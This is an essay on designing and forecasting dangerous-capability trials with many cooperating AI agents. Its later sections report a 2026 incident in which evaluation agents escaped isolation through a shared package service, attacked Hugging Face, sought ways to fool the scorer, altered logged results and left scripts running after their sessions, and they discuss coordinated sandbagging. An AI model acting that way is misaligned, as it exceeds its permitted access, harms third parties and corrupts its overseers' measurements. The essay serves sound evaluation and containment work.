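The evaluators spent $26 million on ten runs with 10,000 agents, and the agents failed every time. Ten failures don't rule out a success rate of one in four, so they are weak evidence for claiming in a safety case that the agents cannot do the task.

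Independent agents give much more evidence for the same money. If 1,000 agents each attempt a task alone and all fail, the evaluators have 1,000 failures, which puts the upper bound on a single attempt's chance of success at 0.3%. If the 1,000 agents cooperate instead, their failure counts only once. This is a good reason to run the independent agents first, because if one of them succeeds, the inability claim is already false and the cooperative trial is unnecessary.

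The same formula gives the number of failed runs evaluators need to rule out a particular attacker. If the attacker can pay for one run of a certain size, evaluators need 59 failed runs of that size to bring the upper bound on the chance of success down to 5%, so they must spend 59 times the attacker's budget. If the attacker instead makes ten runs with groups a tenth as large, the 5% bound has to cover the chance that any of the ten succeeds. Evaluators then need about 584 failed runs at the smaller size, but the total cost is about the same.

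If the attacker has $10,000, the trial would cost the developer about $590,000, which a large developer can afford. If the attacker has $2.6 million, it would cost $153 million. The real ratio of the trial's cost to the attacker's budget may be lower, because a developer can run its own model for less than the public price.

Evaluators with a fixed budget also don't have to run every group size the same number of times. They could make three runs with 10,000 agents, 30 with 1,000, and 100 runs each with 100 agents and with 10, for about $18 million instead of $29 million. If every run failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 63% for groups of 10,000, 9.5% for groups of 1,000, and 3% for groups of 100 and 10. This gives firm results up to 1,000 agents and a rough check at 10,000 that could catch a large jump in ability but not a modest one.

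### What smaller budgets buy

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, limits its FrontierMath Erdős test to $300 or 72 hours per problem. By the estimate above, each of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's run wrote $260 worth of tokens, so Epoch's limit would cover about one agent. The limit would also have ended OpenAI's run before the proof appeared. A failure under this limit is therefore weak evidence about what a large group could do.

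The $300 limit per attempt lets Epoch test many problems. The estimated $2.6 million for Navier–Stokes would pay for more than 8,000 attempts, even if each used the full $300. The cost of a solution includes the failed attempts, so if a model solved one problem in 50, each solution would cost up to $15,000.

The C compiler cost less than a hundredth of the estimate for Navier–Stokes. Ten repetitions would cost about $200,000, so many evaluators could afford a proper trial of that size. The project also showed that agents can increase the cost without making progress. When the compiler was nearly able to build Linux, all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the files, so that each agent looked for faults in a different part.

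Large groups can be cheap to test if the task is short. If the agents in OpenAI's run worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 148,000 tokens per hour on average. At that rate, 1,000 agents would write $3,000 worth of tokens in one hour. A short trial can show whether the message channels and shared files work with many agents and whether the agents can divide a task sensibly, but not whether they still work well together after three days.

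### Ways to spend less

Evaluators can learn more from each run by scoring milestones. AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps, and ten failures that all stop at step 5 are much better evidence of inability than ten that reach step 31. If evaluators counted only complete successes, the two results would look the same. But evaluators choose milestones with a particular route in mind, and a group of agents may find another. Some commentary on OpenAI's proof linked it to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Experts who have read the proof increasingly think it took a different path, according to IT之家. If evaluators had based their milestones on the earlier work, the agents might have received little credit until they finished.

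If one stage of a task is much harder than the rest, evaluators can test that stage alone and give the group the results of the earlier stages. In an attack on a network, for example, the agents could start with access to the outer machines. If the group can't complete the hardest stage from an ideal starting point, it can't complete the whole task by that route. A success is less informative than a failure, because the group might never have reached that stage by itself. The method also misses mistakes that build up from one stage to the next. And evaluators usually learn which stage is hardest by testing single agents, whereas a large group may find that stage easy and fail when it has to combine its results.

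Evaluators can save money by ending the whole trial at the first success, because one genuine success refutes the claim that the model can't do the task. This doesn't affect the upper bound, which applies only when every run fails. They can also stop a run that seems unlikely to succeed, but this is riskier because a slow start doesn't always end in failure. In the digit-recognition task, Park and colleagues' team was behind for the first hour but won. If evaluators stop all runs after 24 hours, their safety case can cover only what the group does in 24 hours. They should also choose the stopping rule before the trial, since they may be tempted to give up sooner on a run whose success would be inconvenient.

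Evaluators can test the harness with a cheaper model. If it costs a twentieth as much, they can rehearse a 1,000-agent run for $13,000 instead of $260,000 and find out whether the message system fails or the sandboxes run out of memory. The cheaper model's score is much less useful, because a weak model may do equally badly at every group size, as GPT-5-nano did in Sander and colleagues' experiment. A cheap model may also lack training for group work. If Brown is right that the Navier–Stokes proof was mostly due to the model, replacing the model removes the main thing the trial is supposed to measure.

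Finally, evaluators can accept slower service. Steinberger's bill would have dropped from $1.3 million to about $300,000 a month without "Fast Mode", according to daily.dev. Slower service takes more of the evaluators' time but otherwise matters little when they are testing a claim about a patient attacker. It does change the result if they are testing what a group can do before a defender reacts, because the agents get less done in each hour.

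## Predicting large groups from small ones

Evaluators who can do many runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, but only a few with 10,000, have to predict the results for the largest groups from the smaller ones. This is difficult because several curves can fit the small-group results equally well but give very different predictions for large groups.

### Fitting a curve and holding back one size

The evaluators first need a quantity to plot. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed period. He warns that two effects can be hard to tell apart in such a trial. If ten agents improve the training by 30% in a day and 100 agents improve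 it by 40%, the additional 90 may have mostly duplicated work, or the last ten percentage points may have been hard to find.

Evaluators can separate the two by letting the ten agents continue until they also reach 40%. If that takes them ten days, the 100 agents worked ten times as fast and wasted nothing. If it takes two days, the extra 90 agents only doubled the speed. A group's speedup is how many times faster than a single agent it reaches a fixed result. If a single agent never reaches that result, the evaluators can measure the time to an earlier milestone.

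Group sizes should increase by a roughly constant factor, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. At each size, the evaluators should use the best design they have found for that size, because a curve fitted to one design's results shows only how that design scales. They should choose the candidate curves in advance and fit them to the results from every size except the largest they can run. They should record each curve's prediction for the largest size before running it.

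The prediction should be a range, because runs vary. If the logarithm of the speedup rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the group size, the 95% prediction interval for one new run is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the predicted log speedup, s is the spread of the runs around the line, and n is the number of runs. The x values are the logs of the group sizes tried, x̄ is their average, x₀ is the log of the new size, and t is about 2. The last term widens the interval as the new size moves away from the tested ones. Suppose the evaluators make five runs at each of the five sizes above, individual runs typically miss the line by about 26%, and the line corresponds to a speedup of N^0.6:

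| Agents | Predicted speedup | 95% interval for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 31 | 18 to 52 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 36 to 110 |
| 10,000 | 251 | 133 to 473 |

Even the interval for 10,000 agents is fairly narrow, but only because the formula assumes that the line stays straight. The interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

If groups of 300, the held-back size, turn out to be only six times as fast as one agent, the straight line is clearly wrong. But predicting 300 agents from groups of up to 100 tests only a threefold jump, which is weak support for a forecast about 10,000. The evaluators can run a harder test on the same data by fitting a curve to groups of up to 10 and predicting the result for 100, then fitting one to groups of up to 30 and predicting the result for 300. If those tenfold forecasts miss by a factor of two, the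 next tenfold forecast needs an interval at least that wide. If the evaluators adjust the curve after seeing the held-back result, they need to test the new curve on another size.

### The power law and its exponent

The simplest candidate is a power law, in which N agents work as fast as N^λ agents that lose nothing by working in parallel. When λ = 1 there is no loss, and when λ = 0 the extra agents add nothing. The exponent comes from economics, where it describes how much sooner a larger workforce finishes a job. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because people working on the same problem get in each other's way or discover the same things.

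Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI, and considers this very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. A thousand agents would then get as much done as 32 to 126 agents working with no loss of efficiency. If every agent uses tokens at the same rate, the thousand would need 8 to 32 times as many tokens as one agent for the same work.

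Understanding AI doesn't give the tasks or group sizes behind Ord's estimate. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-5.6 stop at 16 agents. If the estimate is based on groups of that size, applying it to 1,000 agents means extrapolating to a group about 60 times as large.

Any measured speedup can be converted into an exponent, since λ = log(speedup) / log(N). Doing this for some of the results from OpenAI and Anthropic gives:

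| Comparison | Speedup | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, Brown's rough figure for some benchmarks | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three agents rebuilding a program (Anthropic) | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| Five agents on hard web questions (Anthropic) | 3 | 0.68 |
| Five agents on easy web questions (Anthropic) | 1 | 0 |

The first three values fall within Ord's range, which gives it some support, but none of these groups had more than five agents. The last two rows come from the same model and the same team, so λ depends on the task as well as the model. Anthropic also reported that this team needed a fifth of a single agent's time overall, which would make λ 1. Perhaps a few very long searches account for most of that total.

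The difference between a λ of 0.5 and 0.7 matters a great deal to a safety case. Suppose an attack would take one agent 5,000 hours, and the defenders will notice it after 100. To finish in time, a group has to be 50 times as fast as one agent, which takes about 270 agents if λ is 0.7 and 2,500 if it is 0.5. This calculation assumes that one agent would eventually succeed. If it never would, the group's speedup is undefined and λ can't be used to predict whether the group would succeed.

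### Curves that level off or turn down

Trammell thinks it implausible that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion without limit. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't succeed within ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test an improvement, probably several times over. He argues that the tools available at any moment for dividing, coordinating and recombining work limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

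He also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than this limit has. If so, economists' past estimates of λ describe the part of the curve below the limit and would not show where the curve levels off.

A simple curve with a limit is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for machines with many processors. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, then

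speedup = N / (1 + s(N − 1))

which can never exceed 1/s. With s = 1/6 this equals 1.2N/(1 + 0.2N), which levels off at 6. For ten agents it gives almost exactly the same answer as N^0.6:

| Agents | N^0.6 | 1.2N/(1 + 0.2N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 6.0 |

Evaluators who have tested only one agent and ten agents can't tell whether 1,000 would be six times as fast as one or 63 times as fast. Testing two or four agents would help little, because the two curves are only about 15% apart there and a slightly different exponent could close much of the gap. At 100 agents the curves differ by almost a factor of three, so a few runs of that size would show which one fits, at a tenth of the price of runs with 1,000. Evaluators could check more cheaply by using a single agent's records to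 add up the time it spent on steps that had to wait for earlier ones. If that comes to about a sixth of the total, the curve that predicts a sixfold speedup is more likely.

Amdahl's law never predicts that more agents will make a group slower, but this can happen. In the 1990s, engineers who added processors to servers found that output peaked and then fell sharply, as the blogger mempko, in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, recounts. A standard way to describe this is to add a term for conflicts between pairs:

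speedup = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + cN(N − 1))

With s = 1/6 again and c = 0.0001, the new term lowers the speedup of ten agents by less than half a percent, which no trial would detect. The speedup peaks at 5.4 with about 90 agents and falls to 3.7 with 1,000, so a thousand agents are slower than ten.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam draws a family of curves that agree on the first doubling of agents and then diverge. Under a power law with exponent 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. With exponent 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, and some curves are flatter still. Naam argues that large groups are useful for speed but that their gains on harder problems look logarithmic or worse. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence from groups of up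 to about 100 agents, but he extends the comparison to a billion, where the results can't be known from curves that nobody has checked beyond 100.

### What studies of group size have measured

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of one to eight agents on exam questions. The agents took turns speaking, each after reading the whole discussion so far, and after three rounds the first agent wrote the answer. With small models, accuracy fell as the group grew, while with larger models it typically rose and then fell.

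To test whether the agents were just losing track of a long discussion, Li and colleagues padded the shorter discussions with filler text so that every group had the same amount to read. On abstract algebra, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers conclude that the effort of coordinating caused the decline. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times each, so the decline from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51. Llama-3.1-70B's score on logical reasoning fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight, which is more convincing.

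The rise before the peak also comes partly from Li and colleagues' definitions. They claim the pattern only for systems in which at least two group sizes did as well as a single agent or better, so a system that gets steadily worse as agents join doesn't count against it.

They also cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues that went up to hundreds or thousands of agents. Each agent received information only from its neighbours in a network, and performance followed an S-shaped curve that levels off. The tasks and models differed too, but the contrast makes sense because a discussion that every agent has to read becomes unmanageable much sooner than messages from a few neighbours. The shape of the curve may therefore depend more on the design than on the model.

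In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of one to 32 agents, running a version of the model Kimi K2, build eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call that group size optimal, but total tokens rose with every increase in size, so a single agent used the fewest.

A simple cost formula would produce the same pattern. Suppose a project has a fixed cost F, a cost c for each agent and a cost d that grows with the square of the group:

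total = F + cN + dN²

tokens per agent = F/N + c + dN

The second line is lowest at N = √(F/d), which is 8 if F is 64 times d. At that point, the fixed token use is split among many agents, and coordination doesn't yet use many tokens. This helps with planning how many tokens a trial will need, but the curves measure only token use. They don't show which group size wrote the best software or could do something the others couldn't.

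### An equation that predicts the best design

Kim and colleagues went further than plotting group size and fitted an equation to their 260 configurations. It predicts the success rate from properties of the model and the task, including a general score for the model's ability, and from measurements of how the group worked:

- **overhead:** how many more turns the group takes than a single agent
- **message density:** the number of messages per turn
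- **redundancy:** how similar the agents' outputs are
- **error amplification:** how much extra work coordination failures cause
- **efficiency:** the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent

For configurations left out of the fitting, the equation explains about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373), or 41% with a different measure of the model's ability. An earlier version reported 52%. The equation is much better at ranking designs than at predicting how well they do, and it identifies the best design for 87% of the left-out configurations. An evaluator could use it to decide which designs to try first, but a safety case needs accurate predictions of how well designs perform, and the equation is weak at those.

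The equation also can't replace a trial with a large group, because most of its inputs come from running the group. One of them, efficiency, is calculated partly from the success rate the equation is supposed to predict. To forecast the result for 1,000 agents, evaluators would first have to forecast the group's overhead, redundancy and efficiency, and they have no equation for those. Overhead ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrids, and Kim and colleagues tested no group larger than nine agents.

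### Predicting coverage beyond the number of runs

Independent attempts are easier to predict than cooperating groups, because the agents can't interfere with each other. After k attempts, the share of tasks still unsolved is the average of (1 − p)^k across tasks, where p is a task's chance of success per attempt. Most of the tasks still unsolved then have a p below roughly 1/k, so how fast the share falls with more attempts depends on how many tasks have a very small p.

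To predict the curve beyond the number of runs, evaluators can fit a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It gives

unsolved share = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For large k, this is close to a constant times k^−a. A small a means that many tasks lie close to p = 0, and that the unsolved share falls slowly.

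In Brown and colleagues' experiment on software bugs, a model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If its chance of fixing each bug follows a beta distribution with a = 0.12 and b = 0.65, the distribution matches both figures and predicts about 63% with 1,000 attempts and 72% with 10,000. But both figures also fit a case in which the model can never fix 44% of the bugs and fixes each of the others on 28% of attempts. In that case, making more than 250 attempts would not raise the share of bugs fixed above 56%.

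Results for ten attempts would easily separate these two cases, since the first predicts 35% and the second 54%. Less extreme alternatives are harder to exclude, because 250 attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible bug from one that the model fixes once in 10,000 tries. The forecast for 10,000 attempts depends mainly on the number of such rarely fixed bugs, and the fitted distribution's estimate of that number is a guess.

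Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle a similar problem. A model may behave well in a test with a few thousand queries and still give dangerous help once people have sent it millions. They estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, and then study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. On a suitable scale it grows along a straight line, which they extend:

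−log(−log p_max) = c × log(number of queries) + d

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Extending the line gives a success rate of about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

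The method is promising for a thousand agents that each try a different approach to the same task, because the best approach probably matters more than the average one. But it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who reads the failures and writes better instructions breaks that assumption, and so do agents that learn from each other. Many small probabilities are also hard to estimate by sampling. Jones and colleagues can calculate the probability of a particular short output directly from the model, but this isn't possible for a long attack with many steps.

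### Why forecasts fail, and in which direction

The direction of a forecast's likely error matters as much as its size. A forecast that is too high makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which costs the developer money. One that is too low can lead the developer to release a model that could cause serious harm when many copies work together.

Steps that have to happen in sequence make forecasts too high. In the example of the company porting 1,000 files, ten agents are seven times as fast as one, which corresponds to an exponent of λ = 0.845. With the same exponent, 1,000 agents would be 343 times as fast as one, but they are only 21 times as fast because the longest chain of steps takes 5.1 hours.

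Tasks that only count as passed above some threshold can make forecasts much too low. Suppose an attack requires 20 pieces of information. Each agent has a 5% chance of finding any given piece, and the agents share what they find:

| Agents | Chance of finding a given piece | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | practically zero |
| 10 | 40% | 1 in 85 million |
| 30 | 79% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 89% |

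Evaluators who record only complete successes would see groups of one, three and ten agents all fail, and any curve through those results would be flat. If they record how many pieces each group found, they can see steady progress and work out that 100 agents will probably succeed.

A curve fitted to one group can also stop being accurate when the group's design improves. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that one of Cursor's earlier groups, which built a web browser, had an agent to resolve conflicts between the others' edits. That agent created more bottlenecks than it removed, and the group saved about 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor's later system could handle 1,000 a second. The number of saved changes is a poor measure of progress, but a limit on it can slow all the other work. A curve fitted to the earlier group would have levelled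 off because of how the group combined edits, and would have been little use for judging what the model could do.

New training can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* expects developers to train agents to coordinate, whereas now people often assign the agents' roles by hand. Understanding AI thinks Ord's λ could rise as companies get better at this training. It also says λ may already be higher for AI research, because teams do best on long tasks where they can check their progress. If λ went from 0.6 to 0.8, a thousand agents would work like 251 instead of 63. An exponent measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor, and further training could make it out of date even for the same model.

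Finally, a group may become too large to agree. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo and colleagues (2024) gave groups of up to 1,000 agents a choice between two equally good options. Each agent in turn saw what all the others currently preferred and then made its own choice. In their analysis, the outcome depends on how strongly an agent follows the majority, and this pull weakens as the group grows. If the pull is strong enough, a small chance majority grows until nearly everyone agrees; otherwise it fades and the group stays split.

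The group size at which agreement breaks down depends on the model. It was small for weak models, while some of the strongest could still agree in groups of 1,000. This matters for tasks like porting a program, where the agents must all use the same naming convention but it makes little difference which one. Groups below the critical size do agree, so a forecast based on trials with them would overestimate how well a larger group of peers would do. An attacker can avoid this problem by letting a coordinator decide. The experiment also used models from 2024, which had not been trained for group work in the way OpenAI now trains its models.

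### Which predictions set a limit

Any success sets a lower limit on capability without fitting a curve. An upper limit is harder to establish because it has to hold for designs that nobody has tried.

Some upper limits come from the task. If an experiment needs a cell culture that takes a week to grow, a million agents can't finish it in a day. The growth time limits only speed, and only for methods that include that step. The 5.1-hour limit in the porting example is weaker, because a faster model would take less time for each step.

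Statistics provide another upper limit, but only for further runs of the configuration that the evaluators tested. If n independent attempts all fail, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one success in k more attempts is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If all 10,000 test attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of at least one success is 5% for about 170 further attempts, 26% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The bound is therefore almost useless for assessing the risk from an attacker who can make as many attempts as the evaluators did. It also does not cover agents that cooperate.

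The fitted curves, Kim and colleagues' equation and the forecasts of coverage are all estimates. Where a curve levels off depends on the designs and group sizes in the trial, so it does not show the most the model can do. If several curves fit the data and have passed the test on the held-back size, evaluators should report the range of their predictions and base any safety claim on the highest. In the example with ten agents, they would have to assume that 1,000 agents are 63 times as fast as one until they have tested 100.

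## Keeping a large trial valid and contained

Forecasts from trial results are less reliable when evaluators don't know which agents worked together. OpenAI didn't know this when it ran a large evaluation in July 2026. Agents that it meant to test separately found each other, formed a group of more than 1,000 and attacked another company. As the number of agents in a trial grows, it becomes harder to be sure that the score measures the capability, and the trial itself can do more harm.

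### A test of single agents that became a group trial

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called the flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

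Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the company's own account.

All the sandboxes got their software packages from one internal service. Some agents noticed traces of other agents there and turned the service into a message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mostly hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored them. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

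The group soon had coordinators. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone, though the investigators add that this is hard to know without further experiments. The group never found the general way of fooling the scorer that it was looking for. As a trial, the incident had no control group and no fixed configuration, so while it showed that a large group could break into a real company, it didn't show how many agents were needed to do so.

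### What shared answers do to a success rate

Any success rate or error bar that treats those 1,200 runs as independent is wrong. Suppose a single agent has a 5% chance of solving a task, and evaluators run it 20 times. If the runs are independent, the evaluators will typically see one success. If the first agent to find the answer posts it and the others copy it, they have a 64% chance of seeing 20 successes and a 36% chance of seeing none. After 20 successes, the usual 95% interval for one agent's success rate is 83% to 100%, although the true rate is 5%.

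Contact between agents can also make a model look weaker. Some agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and others spent days on ways to cheat. The 59 failures that would bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 5% need to be independent. If all 59 agents followed one group's failed approach, they may provide little more evidence than a single failed run.

Hidden contact would also ruin the comparison between cooperating and independent agents, because cooperation would seem to add nothing if the "independent" agents were secretly working together too.

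The 1,200 agents were a small share of those OpenAI launched, so the average score may not have changed much. METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so its investigation can't show how large the error was. But OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. The results were therefore least trustworthy for the hardest tasks and the longest runs, which matter most for a safety case because evaluators learn the most about a model's limits from them.

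Another weakness in the scoring was that the agents could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they worked out how within hours. They thought they couldn't use this method, because the paper describing the benchmark had led them to expect a second check on how they got the flag. According to METR, OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have gotten a perfect score.

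This also makes earlier scores on the benchmark harder to interpret. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. If so, models should have failed on at least 269 tasks, but only 198 remain unsolved. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or some recorded successes used a forbidden method.

### A second case, on a public wiki

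The website collusion.wiki documents a similar case from May and June 2026. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an old German-language wiki, although the agents were only supposed to read the web. They were answering questions in several rounds, with plenty of time for the first question and as little as 65 seconds for a later one. Many received questions that others had already answered, so they pooled their answers and tried to find out what would come next. An agent's score would therefore partly depend on how many others had gone before it.

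The authors call their findings preliminary. They saw only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or an evaluation. If it was training, published scores may still be correct. They infer that the agents belonged to OpenAI from the names the agents gave themselves, the internet addresses they used and visits to the wiki by OpenAI employees. They also believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

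The problem doesn't seem confined to OpenAI, since METR mentions reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training its models to collaborate through an official tool. If so, training a model to work better in groups also makes it harder to test a single copy.

### Deciding who may communicate and what counts as a success

Before the trial, evaluators should list the channels the agents may use. For independent agents, the list is empty. For a cooperating group, it might contain one message tool and one shared folder, with a log of everything that passes through them. Using any other channel is then a breach, even if it does no harm.

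The agents should know these rules too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the harness and instructions from its programming product Codex, including instructions to stay within bounds. This could reduce the rate at which the models compromised systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. Such instructions probably lower measured capability only slightly, as long as they leave the assigned target open to attack. But with thousands of agents, even 1% of the earlier rate could mean several breaches.

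The evaluators then have to check that separate runs share nothing. Two sandboxes with no direct connection can still share a package server, a login, a storage account or the open internet. Before the trial, a simple program in one sandbox can write a unique marker to every service it can reach, while a program in another sandbox searches for it. The evaluators should repeat this test after each reset, because material can survive. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model recovered material that agents in earlier runs had left behind. Capable agents may also find links that a simple program misses, so every run should contain its own harmless marker, and the evaluators should search each run's logs for markers from other runs.

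Testers also need to know which tasks are impossible. Including a few is useful because any success on one reveals cheating or a faulty checker. However, impossible tasks drove many of OpenAI's agents to look for a way round the rules, so I would include only a handful, with short time limits.

Finally, the scoring has to separate solved tasks from shared answers:

| What happened | One agent's success rate | The group's success rate |
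|---|---|---|
| An agent solved the task without help | Success | Success |
| Agents solved it by combining partial results | Leave out | One success |
| An agent submitted an answer that a teammate had found | Leave out | No additional success |
| An agent got the answer without doing the task | Not a success; report separately | Not a success; report separately |
| An agent gave up its task to help others | Leave out | Depends on whether the group solved it |
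| The evaluators stopped the run | Unresolved | Unresolved |

When a group is authorised to work together, sharing partial results is the purpose of the trial, but if 100 agents submit the same answer, that counts as one solved task. Cases in the fourth row, where an agent breaks the scorer, need a separate report because the agent may have shown a more dangerous ability than the one the task was testing.

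In July, the affected runs were mostly on the hardest tasks, so leaving those runs out of the score would make the model look better than it is. It is safer to repeat those tasks in an environment where the agents have no contact.

### Limits on the group and a way to stop it

OpenAI had opportunities to stop earlier. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were already using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

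The evaluators should therefore decide beforehand what will end the trial, such as any contact with a system not on the approved list. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

An hour would probably have been fast enough in July. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others took a few hours to join in. The agents then needed just under 13 hours to go from running their first command on one machine to controlling several groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for.

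One command has to stop everything, including any programs the agents have started. In July, some agents left behind scripts that could send messages after the agents had finished. The command should also work from outside the systems the agents can reach, since agents that gain control of those systems might be able to disable it.

Caps on spending and actions limit the damage if nobody notices a problem. They have to apply to the whole group, because 1,000 agents that may each send 1,000 requests an hour can together send a million. A group cap on requests might have exposed the traffic of early July before it overloaded the service. But caps are part of the configuration being tested, so if a group fails with a limit of 10,000 requests, that is weak evidence of what an attacker without one could do.

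Stopping a run also affects what evaluators can learn from it. Early on 12 July, many agents ended at the same moment, probably before they had submitted their answers. METR couldn't determine why. An evaluator who recorded those runs as failures would underestimate the model.

### When one agent's choice to hold back spreads

A model may deliberately underperform in a dangerous-capability test, but this is hard to keep up across many independent copies. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 95% chance of holding back and, if it tries, a 5% chance of success. About 50 agents will still try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If one agent decides with the same odds and the others follow it, the chance of at least one success drops to 5%.

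METR doesn't report that any group hid its ability from evaluators in this way, and the agents in July were trying hard to get good scores. But two of its observations show the mechanism is possible. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice their own tasks. One of those asked had a very large budget left and hesitated, but agreed after others told it to go ahead. Another agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

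But restraint didn't always spread. One agent decided that the Hugging Face attack was malicious and stayed out of it, while over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in. An agent that argues for restraint might also be ignored.

One way to measure the risk that agents will be persuaded to fail on purpose is to run a harmless trial, plant a message urging the group to fail, and count how many agents comply. In a real trial, evaluators can give the same tasks to isolated copies. If the group does worse than the isolated copies, either it is badly organised or its members are holding back. The logs may help evaluators tell which, since a drop in effort just after a particular message suggests that the message caused it.

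None of this detects copies that reason alike and so all decide to hold back without communicating. Cutting every communication channel therefore doesn't make the copies' decisions independent. METR observed that agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, perhaps also because they reason alike.

### What it took to read the logs

Somebody has to read what the agents did to find out whether they shared answers or held back. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files. They identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them.

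Three people could not read all this, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits. They wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent that had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

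GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but the investigators weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a different model for the analysis might be safer, though it could make just as many ordinary mistakes.

The logs may also be incomplete. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and suspected that these held only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated their check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of it. For the final set of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the author or likely author of 99. Any large trial could use this check, which needs only two separate records of the same events.

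In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had also altered the recorded result of an action. The alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Evaluators should therefore keep a second record where the agents can't reach it.

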